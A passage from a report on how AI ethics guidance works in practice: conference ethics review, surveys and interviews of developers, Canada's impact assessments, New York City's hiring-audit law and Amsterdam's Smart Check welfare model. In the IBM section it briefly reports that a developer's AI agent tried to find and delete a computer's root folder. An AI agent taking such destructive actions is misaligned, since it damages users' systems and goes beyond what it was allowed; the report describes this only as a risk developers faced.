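The panel comes close to being a forum in Bovens's sense, but it judges plans rather than past conduct. The organisers intended to review each project again with its annual grant report, which would be closer to accountability. The panel had been running for five years by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024). That should be long enough to check whether the first teams kept their promises. All the panellists in the first year were academics, and Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation.

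### Impact statements and ethics flags at AI conferences

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required authors to write broader impact statements. Boyarskaya and colleagues found failures of imagination in these statements. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, note that other studies have also found that discussion of harms and limitations varies.

NeurIPS authors had little reason to be frank about harms in their broader impact statements, because they were trying to get their papers accepted. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) makes a similar point about applicants for research funding, who have little incentive to mention harm because funders' criteria tend to stress public benefit. NeurIPS authors also wrote the statement at the end of a project, when they had already chosen their data and methods.

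In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and adopted ethics guidelines. Nishi and colleagues report that NeurIPS accepted several papers that year on condition that their authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

ICLR, another large AI conference, lets reviewers flag a paper for ethics review. It also publishes every submission and review, so Nishi and colleagues could follow flagged papers after they left the conference. They found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They identified later versions of 446 of these papers and compared them with the ICLR submissions.

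| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 | 34% |
| Change to methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last group included removing details that identified people, obtaining consent and adding safety tests. Even these changes may not have resulted from the flag.

Comparing what authors wrote before and after review gives better evidence of behaviour than a survey does. But the comparison excludes authors who satisfied the reviewers and got their papers accepted, and those who gave up a project because of a flag. Some authors may also have been right to change nothing. Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 papers and found that, in most of them, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern.

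In those histories, authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version after a rejection. Three authors agreed to interviews. One described rewriting the introduction and abstract but leaving the methods and results essentially unchanged, and saw review as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

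### Why a panel might achieve more than a text

The ACM code had no detectable effect on developers' choices, but more than half of the Stanford respondents said the panel had influenced their design. Part of this contrast may come from how researchers measured the effects. If McNamara and colleagues had instead asked developers whether the code had influenced them, many might have said yes. If Bernstein and colleagues had compared proposals with finished projects, they might have found fewer changes than respondents reported.

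If the contrast is real, the obvious explanation is money, because Stanford's researchers could not start spending until they had dealt with the panel's concerns. The ACM has no such power over developers because, as Corrêa and colleagues point out, nobody needs a licence to write software. The concessions that disappeared after rejection by ICLR also suggest that authors respond to reviewers mainly while reviewers can affect the outcome.

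But a panel differs from written guidance in other ways. Stanford's panel usually saw a project before the researchers had collected their data, when changes were still easy to make. Its comments were about the specific project, so researchers did not have to work out how a general principle applied to it. A panel also gives teams an audience. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself by missing an obvious one. A panel that could not withhold funding might have had the same effect.

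Tying the review to funding may matter most for getting people to take part. Every researcher surveyed was willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those who had not needed to respond to the panel would do so only if the funder required it. All of those who had responded to the panel would do it voluntarily. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a voluntary panel would lose some of the researchers who had never worked closely with one.

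A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Funders would take projects they had already decided to support, ask every team for a statement of risks, and assign the teams at random to three groups.

| Group | Help for the team | Release of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A code of ethics with examples | Immediately |
| Advice | The same text, plus comments from a panel and a meeting | Immediately |
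| Condition | The same text, comments and meeting | When the panel is satisfied |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of project-specific advice, and comparing the advice and condition groups would show the effect of withholding money. To test timing, the funders could add a group that meets the panel only after collecting its data.

A year after the last payment, assessors who did not know which group each team was in would compare each team's proposal with the data it used, the tests it ran and the system it released. The delay matters because a team might keep its promises only while the funder still owes it money. The assessors should also look for hazards that neither the team nor the panel had listed.

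The trial would have to be large. Suppose 15% of teams change their design after advice alone and 30% do so when money depends on it. The funders would need about 360 projects, 120 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Stanford reviewed 41 in its first year, so it would need almost nine years at that rate. Several universities or a national research funder would have to take part. A much smaller trial could easily produce a null result, as the ACM experiment did, which might mean either that there was no effect or that there were too few participants.

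## What people who build AI say in surveys and interviews

A trial of that size would show whether outside help changes what teams produce, but not why so many teams make little use of it. To learn why, researchers have mostly asked the people who build AI. Respondents describe how they notice hazards, record them and change systems, but these accounts are all self-reported. They rarely mention being accountable to anyone outside their organisation, although a study of Dutch public bodies examines internal checks.

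### Developers of AI agents at IBM

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for *The Perils of Agency*. All of them had built AI agents for users. Agents act on other systems, so their mistakes can do direct damage. IBM's cybersecurity team caught one developer's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its files.

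Before the interview, each developer chose from eight ethical principles the three that most concerned them for their product, and rated the relevance of various risks under those three. In the roughly hour-long interview, they ranked five of the relevant risks. They then drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the team's measures against each.

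The developers talked most about problems that would stop the product from working or selling. Nineteen raised inaccurate models, 16 raised actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 raised leaks of confidential or personal information. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers recognized risks close to the product better than wider social harms, such as job losses. The developers' choice of principles supports this, since 24 of the 35 put performance and testing in their top three and only two put fairness there. Those two both later ranked discriminatory actions last of their five risks.

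However, the study's design may exaggerate the neglect of social harms. Job losses came under "wellbeing", a principle that only three developers chose, so the other 32 never had to rate them. Lee and colleagues also list privacy among the neglected concerns, yet 18 developers chose "privacy protection and security". These developers worried about leaks, sometimes because their clients did. They said less about how much personal data an agent needs, though collecting more than necessary is a problem for users even if nothing leaks.

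Nine developers said agents were too new for established practices or expertise to exist, so they relied on their own judgement. One described having to "learn on your own" with "zero resources available". IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software at the time, but Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered agents. Suitable guidance may not have been written yet, or the developers may never have seen it.

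The developers reported changing their systems, often by giving the agent less freedom. They made it ask for approval, removed tools or replaced its own planning with a fixed sequence of steps. These measures also made the agent less useful, so developers had to trade safety against the usefulness they had built it for. One developer had settled for a disclaimer and called it "a crappy solution".

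### What earlier interviews found

Many of these problems are older than AI agents. For *Implementing Ethics in AI*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) held eight interviews in Finland about three healthcare AI projects. The developers considered only physical harm relevant and thought their systems could not cause any. One, who worked on a tool for detecting social marginalisation, saw that it might affect how a region distributed money or lead a school to take useless action, but added that "no one is going to die because of it". Developers could imagine other bad effects too, but they had no method for analysing them, and ethics was not a formal requirement of the projects.

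*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), by the same team, reports similar views from interviews with six people at five companies. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful but that their AI development practices did not do so. The paper concludes that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and makes them more aware of them. But it supports this with a quote from the developer of a medical system, who said that because the rules were so clear, "we consequently think about these things [ethics] even less". This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that under laws such as the AI Act, developers may deal properly with every hazard the law mentions and stop looking for others.

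In Australia, researchers interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, the national science agency, in 2021. Two papers appear to draw on the same interviews, so they count as one body of evidence. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual risk assessment as "done-once-and-forget". A single assessment can still improve a system, as when a long privacy assessment led one interviewee's team to build in privacy controls. But it cannot catch hazards that appear later, as the system learns from new data. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) adds that the assessments were not designed for AI and usually considered each ethical risk in isolation.

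Ethical aims at CSIRO were often too vague to test. For example, a project leader might say that forecasting grass yields would help the environment, without stating a result that anyone could check. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, fairness in 10 and human-centred values in 3.

Academic researchers have more freedom to choose their projects, but they don't seem to look further ahead. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. All 20 said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of their research. But none did so proactively, even though 18 had already seen their own work have such consequences.

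Some researchers thought that well-intentioned research was unlikely to do harm. Others relied on their university's institutional review board, which is not supposed to consider long-range effects. Do and colleagues also blame a lack of formal methods and an academic culture that rewards fast publication. Several researchers wanted a checklist or examples of past problems.

These groups differ too much to show whether practice has improved since 2019. But the same narrow idea of harm recurs across them, much like the failures of imagination in conference papers. The Finnish developers looked for physical injury, and the IBM developers looked for damage to the product. Either group could overlook an unfair system that worked well.

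### A survey across 43 countries

Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how common a view is. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited two-thirds of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through online forums and social media. The figures below are for the 307 who had experience of developing AI.

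At least 88% of respondents were somewhat familiar or better with the principles of data protection, transparency and accountability, and 76% with democracy and the rule of law. Only about 58% to 62% were that familiar with government initiatives meant to put principles into practice, such as the AI Act and the NIST framework. "Somewhat familiar" is a low bar, since it might mean having read a news article.

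Managers knew the initiatives best, while testers and security or privacy specialists knew them least. North Americans were more familiar than others with every initiative except the AI Act, which Europeans knew best. These differences by role and region remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Only one difference in familiarity with the principles remained significant, with women reporting more familiarity than men.

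Baldwin and colleagues also asked people in each role which measures they or their companies used.

| Role | Most common measures | Less common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Ethics training (60%) and ethics guidelines (60%) | Regular ethics audits (52%) |
| Developers | Evaluating the model's results for bias (60%) | Algorithms designed to reduce bias (28%) |
| Testers | Testing results for vulnerable groups (67%) | Checking that fairness rules work in the model (20%) |
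| Security and privacy specialists | Access controls (92%) | Working with developers to identify risks (33%) |

The questions differed by role, so the table does not show that security specialists care less about bias than developers do. There were also only 20 testers and 13 security specialists.

Answers also varied somewhat by region. Among managers, 57% of North Americans reported an ethics committee and 64% of Europeans reported ethics guidelines. Outside those regions, 87% reported regular audits, but that figure is probably based on about 15 people. Developers in Europe tended to favour user feedback, while those in North America tended to favour cleaning the data.

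When managers were asked who was responsible for following ethical principles, and could name several parties, 64% named the development team and the same share named upper management. Only 43% named the legal team or an ethics committee. One of the IBM developers, however, said "I'm the tech guy" and saw anything beyond making the agent as reproducible as possible as the organisation's responsibility. A hazard may go unrecorded if managers and developers each think the other is dealing with it.

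Baldwin and colleagues also asked respondents to describe risks to fairness in their own work and how they reduced them. About 41% answered that there were none, and another 20% preferred not to say. Some of those who reported no risks may have worked on systems with little risk of unfairness. Others may not have given the question much thought, like the data scientist in the sticky-story study who immediately said a project raised no concerns.

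### Three lines of defence in Dutch public bodies

Many organisations try to prevent confusion about responsibility with a model called the "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists who write policies, advise the first line and check that it follows the rules. The third is internal auditors, who are independent of management, test whether the other two lines work, and report to the organisation's governing body. At a city council that screens job applicants with AI, the first line would include the recruitment department and the tool's developers, the second might be an ethics officer, and the third would be the council's internal auditor.

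Sattlegger and Bharosa (2024), in *Embedding ethical AI risks in public sector risk management practice*, studied how Dutch public bodies manage the ethical risks of AI. The Dutch tax administration had used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk in applications for childcare benefits, which led to false accusations of fraud. Sattlegger and Bharosa interviewed 11 people and ran a survey that 72 professionals started and 54 mostly completed.

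Of the respondents, 94% wanted risk management to include ethical risks, but only 20% said their organisation already included ethical AI risks. Responsibilities were unclear in every line.

| Line | Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Duties to identify and reduce ethical risks are clearly assigned | 17% | 63% |
| First | It is clear who starts and carries out impact assessments | 41% | 43% |
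| Second | It is clear who checks the quality of those assessments | 24% | 48% |
| Second | It is clear whom developers, owners and users can ask for advice | 24% | 53% |
| Third | Independent audits of risk management take place | 23% | 64% |

About 47% of respondents said their organisation used the three lines model, but mainly for privacy and data security, and several added that it existed only on paper. Some organisations had appointed ethics officers, who stressed that they advised but did not supervise. Others gave the job to privacy officers, who tended to put privacy above other values. One respondent said that without a formal process, responsibility fell on the individual developer.

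The model could help these organisations notice jobs that nobody is doing. But even a perfect third line would not make them accountable to anyone outside, because the auditor reports to the organisation's own leaders. Sattlegger and Bharosa acknowledge that the model does not fully cover what public bodies owe the public, and they want it to include citizens' views. They recruited respondents partly through their own professional networks, so the percentages describe those respondents and not the Dutch public sector as a whole.

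### How far to trust the answers

People who agree to talk about risk probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Lee and colleagues deliberately recruited developers who had already worked on the risks of their agents. Baldwin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving the word "ethics" out of their description of the survey, but still relied on volunteers.

Respondents may also want to look good. In the survey, 68% of people with development experience said they considered ethical principles "always" or "often" in their work, but none of the 20 academics interviewed by Do and colleagues considered unintended consequences proactively. The groups and questions differ, but an interviewer can also ask for an example, while survey respondents can tick a box without giving one. One AI researcher in the survey said of the ethics statements in scientific papers, "Honestly I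 lie", and a count of such statements would have included that researcher's as good practice.

None of these researchers watched people at work or inspected what they built. If anything, both biases should make practice look better than it is, so the admissions of neglect are fairly credible. The reasons people give for the neglect are less credible, because it is easier to tell an interviewer that there was no guidance or no time than to admit to a lack of interest.

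### Whether people lack guidance or power

The IBM study gives the most detailed list of obstacles.

| Obstacle | Developers who mentioned it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Engineering work needed for the measures | 22 |
| Measures that behave inconsistently | 17 |
| Limited responsibility for the risk, or parts owned by another team | 15 |
| No mature measures available | 13 |
| Worse performance by the agent | 12 |
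| Competing business priorities | 10 |
| No good way to assess the risk | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |
| No established guidance or expertise for identifying risks | 9 |

Guidance ranks among the smaller problems in Lee and colleagues' count, but the count is a poor indicator of how much guidance might help people notice a hazard. The researchers asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of each measure, which invites people to talk about burdens such as lack of time. They also asked about a risk that the team had already noticed and tried to reduce, so hazards the team had missed would not come up in the answers.

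In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, 60% of developers wanted access to ethical guidelines and best practices, and 55% wanted to work with ethicists and legal experts. But the question was about training and resources, so developers had little opportunity to report that they lacked authority.

One IBM developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security flaw. The other team did not consider fixing it a priority, so the developer's team had to find a way around it. Better guidance would not have helped, because the developer already understood the problem but could not get it fixed. The Finnish healthcare developers were worse off, since they had concerns but no method for addressing them and no formal requirement to justify the time.

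The academics are the best evidence that power over what gets built is not enough to make people anticipate harms. Professors largely decide what their groups work on, yet those in the study did not look for harmful consequences in advance. One junior professor felt responsible but "incredibly ill-equipped" to do anything useful. Authority did make a difference when a senior researcher knew what to look for. A doctoral student recalled a supervisor turning down an idea because it could have harmful uses.

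Lack of specific guidance therefore seems to be the greater obstacle to noticing harms beyond the product. Once developers notice a harm, their lack of power seems to be the greater obstacle to addressing it, and this is probably the harder problem for companies to solve. A good set of examples can improve a developer's list of harms in an afternoon, but it cannot give the developer another month before release or control over a colleague's code. The law can sometimes make up for developers' lack of power. Eleven of the IBM developers prioritized certain risks because ignoring them could have legal or financial consequences, a reason that even a manager who thinks only about the product will accept.

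## What public records show about impact assessments and bias audits

Some laws and policies require organisations to publish documents that outsiders can check, whereas interviews depend on what people choose to tell a researcher. Canada requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they automate decisions about people, and New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software. These records are evidence of the second step, recording a hazard. Amsterdam's records go further because the city tried out a welfare model on real applicants and later disclosed how it had performed.

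### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has since 2019 covered computer systems that make or support official decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit. A federal department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using such a system, and update it later.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

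| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other measures to reduce risk | 37 | 67 |
| **All questions about measures** | **41** | **77** |

The impact questions cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health and income, and ask how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse it. A team that answers them honestly has to think about ethical hazards that no accuracy test would reveal. It has to do so early, because departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use.

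Suppose a department is designing a tool to help decide who gets a disability benefit, and its answers to the risk questions add up to 91 of a possible 169 points. That is 54%, which puts the tool at Level III. If the department also has at least 62 of the 77 points available for measures (80%), it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The score then falls to 77.35, or 46% of the maximum, and the tool drops to Level II. With 61 points for measures, the tool would have stayed at Level III.

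The level determines the department's duties. The table combines the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scoring rules with its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) and an earlier report, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of its policy team.

| Level | Risk score | Outside experts | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
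| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None beyond those for every system, such as testing and a way to challenge decisions |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Public notice of the automation; an explanation to anyone refused a benefit or service |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | As for Level II, plus a human final decision and a contingency plan |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | As for Level III |

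In the example, a single point for measures determines whether a person has to make the final decision on each disability claim. Any system with thresholds has cases like this. The way departments can earn the points is harder to defend. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 87% and get the reduction.

The instruction for unanswered questions is worse, because it can leave a team with fewer duties when it knows less about its system. A department that does not know an answer should "select the lowest score option". Suppose the team behind the benefit tool had not looked into some aspects of its data, and the missing answers were worth seven points. The tool's risk score would be 84, just under 50%, which would put it at Level II without any reduction.

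### What peer review adds in Canada

Peer review is the main protection against a score that is too low. Reviewers first compare the department's answers with its documents. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department resolves it. They then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy and security, and write a report with recommendations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat expects reviewers to have at least five years' relevant experience, or a suitable mix of experience and education, and suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

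The department has some room to avoid embarrassment from a review. It chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although it must deal with any conflict of interest. Before the system goes into use, it must publish either the full review or a plain-language summary, which it writes in consultation with the reviewer. It should also respond to the recommendations and explain what it will change or why it won't, but it only has to consider publishing that response.

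Peer review checks whether a department has scored its system too low, but it is not required for systems at Level I, which have the lowest scores.

Despite these rules, there is little evidence of what reviews have changed in practice. When Bitar and colleagues wrote their report, departments did not have to publish anything about a review or complete it by any particular stage. The report recommended the publication rule that now applies.

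Departments had published five assessments by then. Bitar and colleagues attributed the low number to the pandemic, a lack of awareness, and the policy covering only systems that departments had developed or bought since April 2020. The count is several years old, and the number has probably grown. Even a current count would be hard to interpret without a list of the systems that needed an assessment.

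The evidence on whether assessments are complete is also limited. When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted stakeholders on the third review, they asked for higher-quality assessments that were easier to find, and for a public register of automated decision systems. These requests suggest they were dissatisfied with the early assessments, but do not show how many had gaps or how serious the gaps were.

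Under the general framework for federal policies, the consequences of not complying with the policy range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals. At the time of the third review, the Secretariat, which departments answer to, had not disciplined anyone under the directive.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to private employers that use software based on machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

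The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The auditor divides each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances, by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men, or 50%, and 30 of 100 women, or 30%. The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

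American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool in this example would have to advance 40 of the 100 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The impact ratio can also hide a problem. The invented recruitment tool described earlier initially gave low scores to 10% of qualified applicants without a career gap and 22% of those with one. If a quarter of the qualified women had gaps and none of the men did, 87% of the women and 90% of the men would avoid a low score. The ratio would be 0.97, which looks excellent, even though qualified women with a gap would be more than twice as likely to get a low score as qualified applicants without one.

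Still, unlike a list of hazards, an audit of this kind can reveal a difference between groups that nobody on the team had thought of, because the auditor measures results and does not need to guess the cause. The law requires these figures only for race, ethnicity and sex, not for age or disability.

### How many employers posted audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices about the use of a tool, but only 11 with both. Most of the employers hire graduates of Cornell University, so the figures may not apply to shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that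 employers send only to applicants.

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether the 95% of employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools, and others may use them in ways the law does not cover. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered.

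Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning a missing audit is not evidence of a violation. When they contacted the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

The argument is correct, and it means we cannot estimate how many employers break the law. But it does not show that employers comply. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

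Employers have a financial reason not to publish an audit that finds problems. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could help the other side win it. When an employer pays for an audit, finds a problem and hides the result, the law has worked at the first two steps, noticing and recording a hazard, but has given the employer a reason to avoid the fourth.

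Lawmakers could largely solve the counting problem by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement of whether the law applies to them and why. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for providers who decide that a listed system is not high-risk. Some employers would still give bad reasons, but inspectors could check them.

One employer that uses automated hiring tools elsewhere told the researchers that, to comply with the law, it had not used them for jobs in New York City. This is the clearest sign that the law changed anyone's behaviour. The decision protects applicants in New York from any bias in those tools but does not fix the tools for applicants elsewhere.

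### What the published audits contain

The audits that employers do publish are hard to rely on. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while the earlier study by Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386. Much of the difference comes from counting audits rather than individual ratios. A single audit can contain many ratios, for race, sex and combinations of the two, and one low ratio is enough to put the audit in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

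Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.08.

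Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely, since it assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group. If the missing applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share falls to 28%. Even at 28%, a published ratio of 0.85 is not reassuring.

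The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applications, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores differ little between groups on average, so an audit based on them provides no information about the tool.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool to get a larger sample. But employers set different cut-off scores, and a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The company can then comply with the law without learning whether its own use of the tool is fair. This is close to what Edelman called symbolic compliance, although the company may sincerely believe it learned the answer from the audit.

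Vendors and auditors sometimes claimed far more than their data could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law during the law's first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

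The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these included possible problems with the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined.

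The 17 are potential violations, and the city has not confirmed them. Still, two groups of officials reached very different totals from the same public documents, so the result depended heavily on who checked and how. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Its commissioner at the time had told the city council that June that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

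The department took all 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. It therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply, and left out the much larger number that had posted nothing.

Otherwise, the department mainly waited for complaints, and it received few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it was very unlikely to get such evidence from a complaint system that worked this poorly.

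The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, train its staff to handle them, consult the technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than what it agreed to do, because they leave employers that publish nothing at little risk of enforcement.

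A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over the department in January 2026. The first priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. By November, the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

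The department is now better able to enforce Local Law 144, but it is less clear whether it will. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still told employers that compliance could tighten quickly "if" the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. The same briefing describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits.

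### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2021, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. The city wanted to avoid repeating the childcare benefits disaster, in which people were falsely accused of fraud, according to Trouw, a Dutch newspaper that examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports.

Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment designed for algorithms, and an ethics guide. The city also consulted outside experts and its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic contributes to a score. According to *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post on a speaker's blog called The Digital Speaker,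 the model used 15 characteristics, none of them sensitive.

Leaving out the sensitive data was not enough to prevent bias, as with career gaps in the recruitment tool. Tests showed that Smart Check was biased against migrants and men. The developers then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others so that the model would learn a different pattern. The revised model did better in tests.

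Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the model's design and use, but the council also objected to the project, and the city went ahead. Developers can correct an error rate if somebody points it out, but that doesn't answer people who think the city should not be scoring welfare applicants for suspicion at all.

The city then piloted Smart Check on live applications. It was still neither fair nor effective, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's page on the investigation. The model was now biased against different groups, women and Dutch nationals. The city scrapped it, and the register lists September 2023 as its end date.

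Suppose, as an invented example, that a model wrongly flags 30 of every 100 honest migrants and 20 of every 100 honest Dutch applicants. After reweighting, it wrongly flags 22 of every 100 in each group in a test on old cases. The rates are equal only for those cases. New applicants may have different jobs, households or reasons for applying, and the model might wrongly flag 18 of every 100 honest migrants and 27 of every 100 honest Dutch applicants. Correcting for nationality can also shift errors between men and women, unless the developers check both at once.

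### Two readings of the Amsterdam case

Smart Check can be read as a failure of guidance. The city had time, money, expert advice and good intentions, and it did most of what the guidance recommends. It still built a biased model and used it on real people. The assessments did not predict which groups the model would harm in the pilot. The people who knew most about being on benefits objected, but the project went ahead. If a city this careful could not produce a fair model, a city that rushes through the same checklists is unlikely to produce one.

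The case can also be read as a success, because the city looked for bias before release, found it, changed the model, tested it again under real conditions and stopped when the results were poor. Many organisations would not have measured errors by group, and would have kept using the model without knowing whom it harmed. The city also disclosed several versions of the model and data from the pilot in response to a public records request, so journalists could check its work.

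The second reading is more convincing about the testing, which worked as it should, but the first is more convincing about the consultation. A panel that can comment on the design but cannot stop the project is useful for finding hazards, but the city had decided in advance how much the panel's objections could count. If the city had given more weight to the council's doubts, it might have reached the same decision before involving any real applicants.

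A single case cannot show how much the guidance contributed. Amsterdam's officials were already determined to avoid another scandal, and they might have tested for bias even without an ethics guide. The decision to stop also does not show that the old method, in which caseworkers choose whom to investigate, is better. The city would have to measure caseworkers' errors in the same way to find out whether they treat women and migrants more fairly than the model did.

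### Audits of how governments manage their own AI

Amsterdam knew which model it was testing, but some other governments don't have a full list of the AI systems they use. In 2023, the New York State Comptroller criticised New York City's agencies for managing AI in an "incomplete and ad hoc" way. By April 2026, the city had only partly carried out the resulting recommendations, according to Route Fifty's article on the Comptroller's follow-up report, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

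The city had written definitions, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of AI tools. But it still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, which is progress, though the list could still be far from complete.

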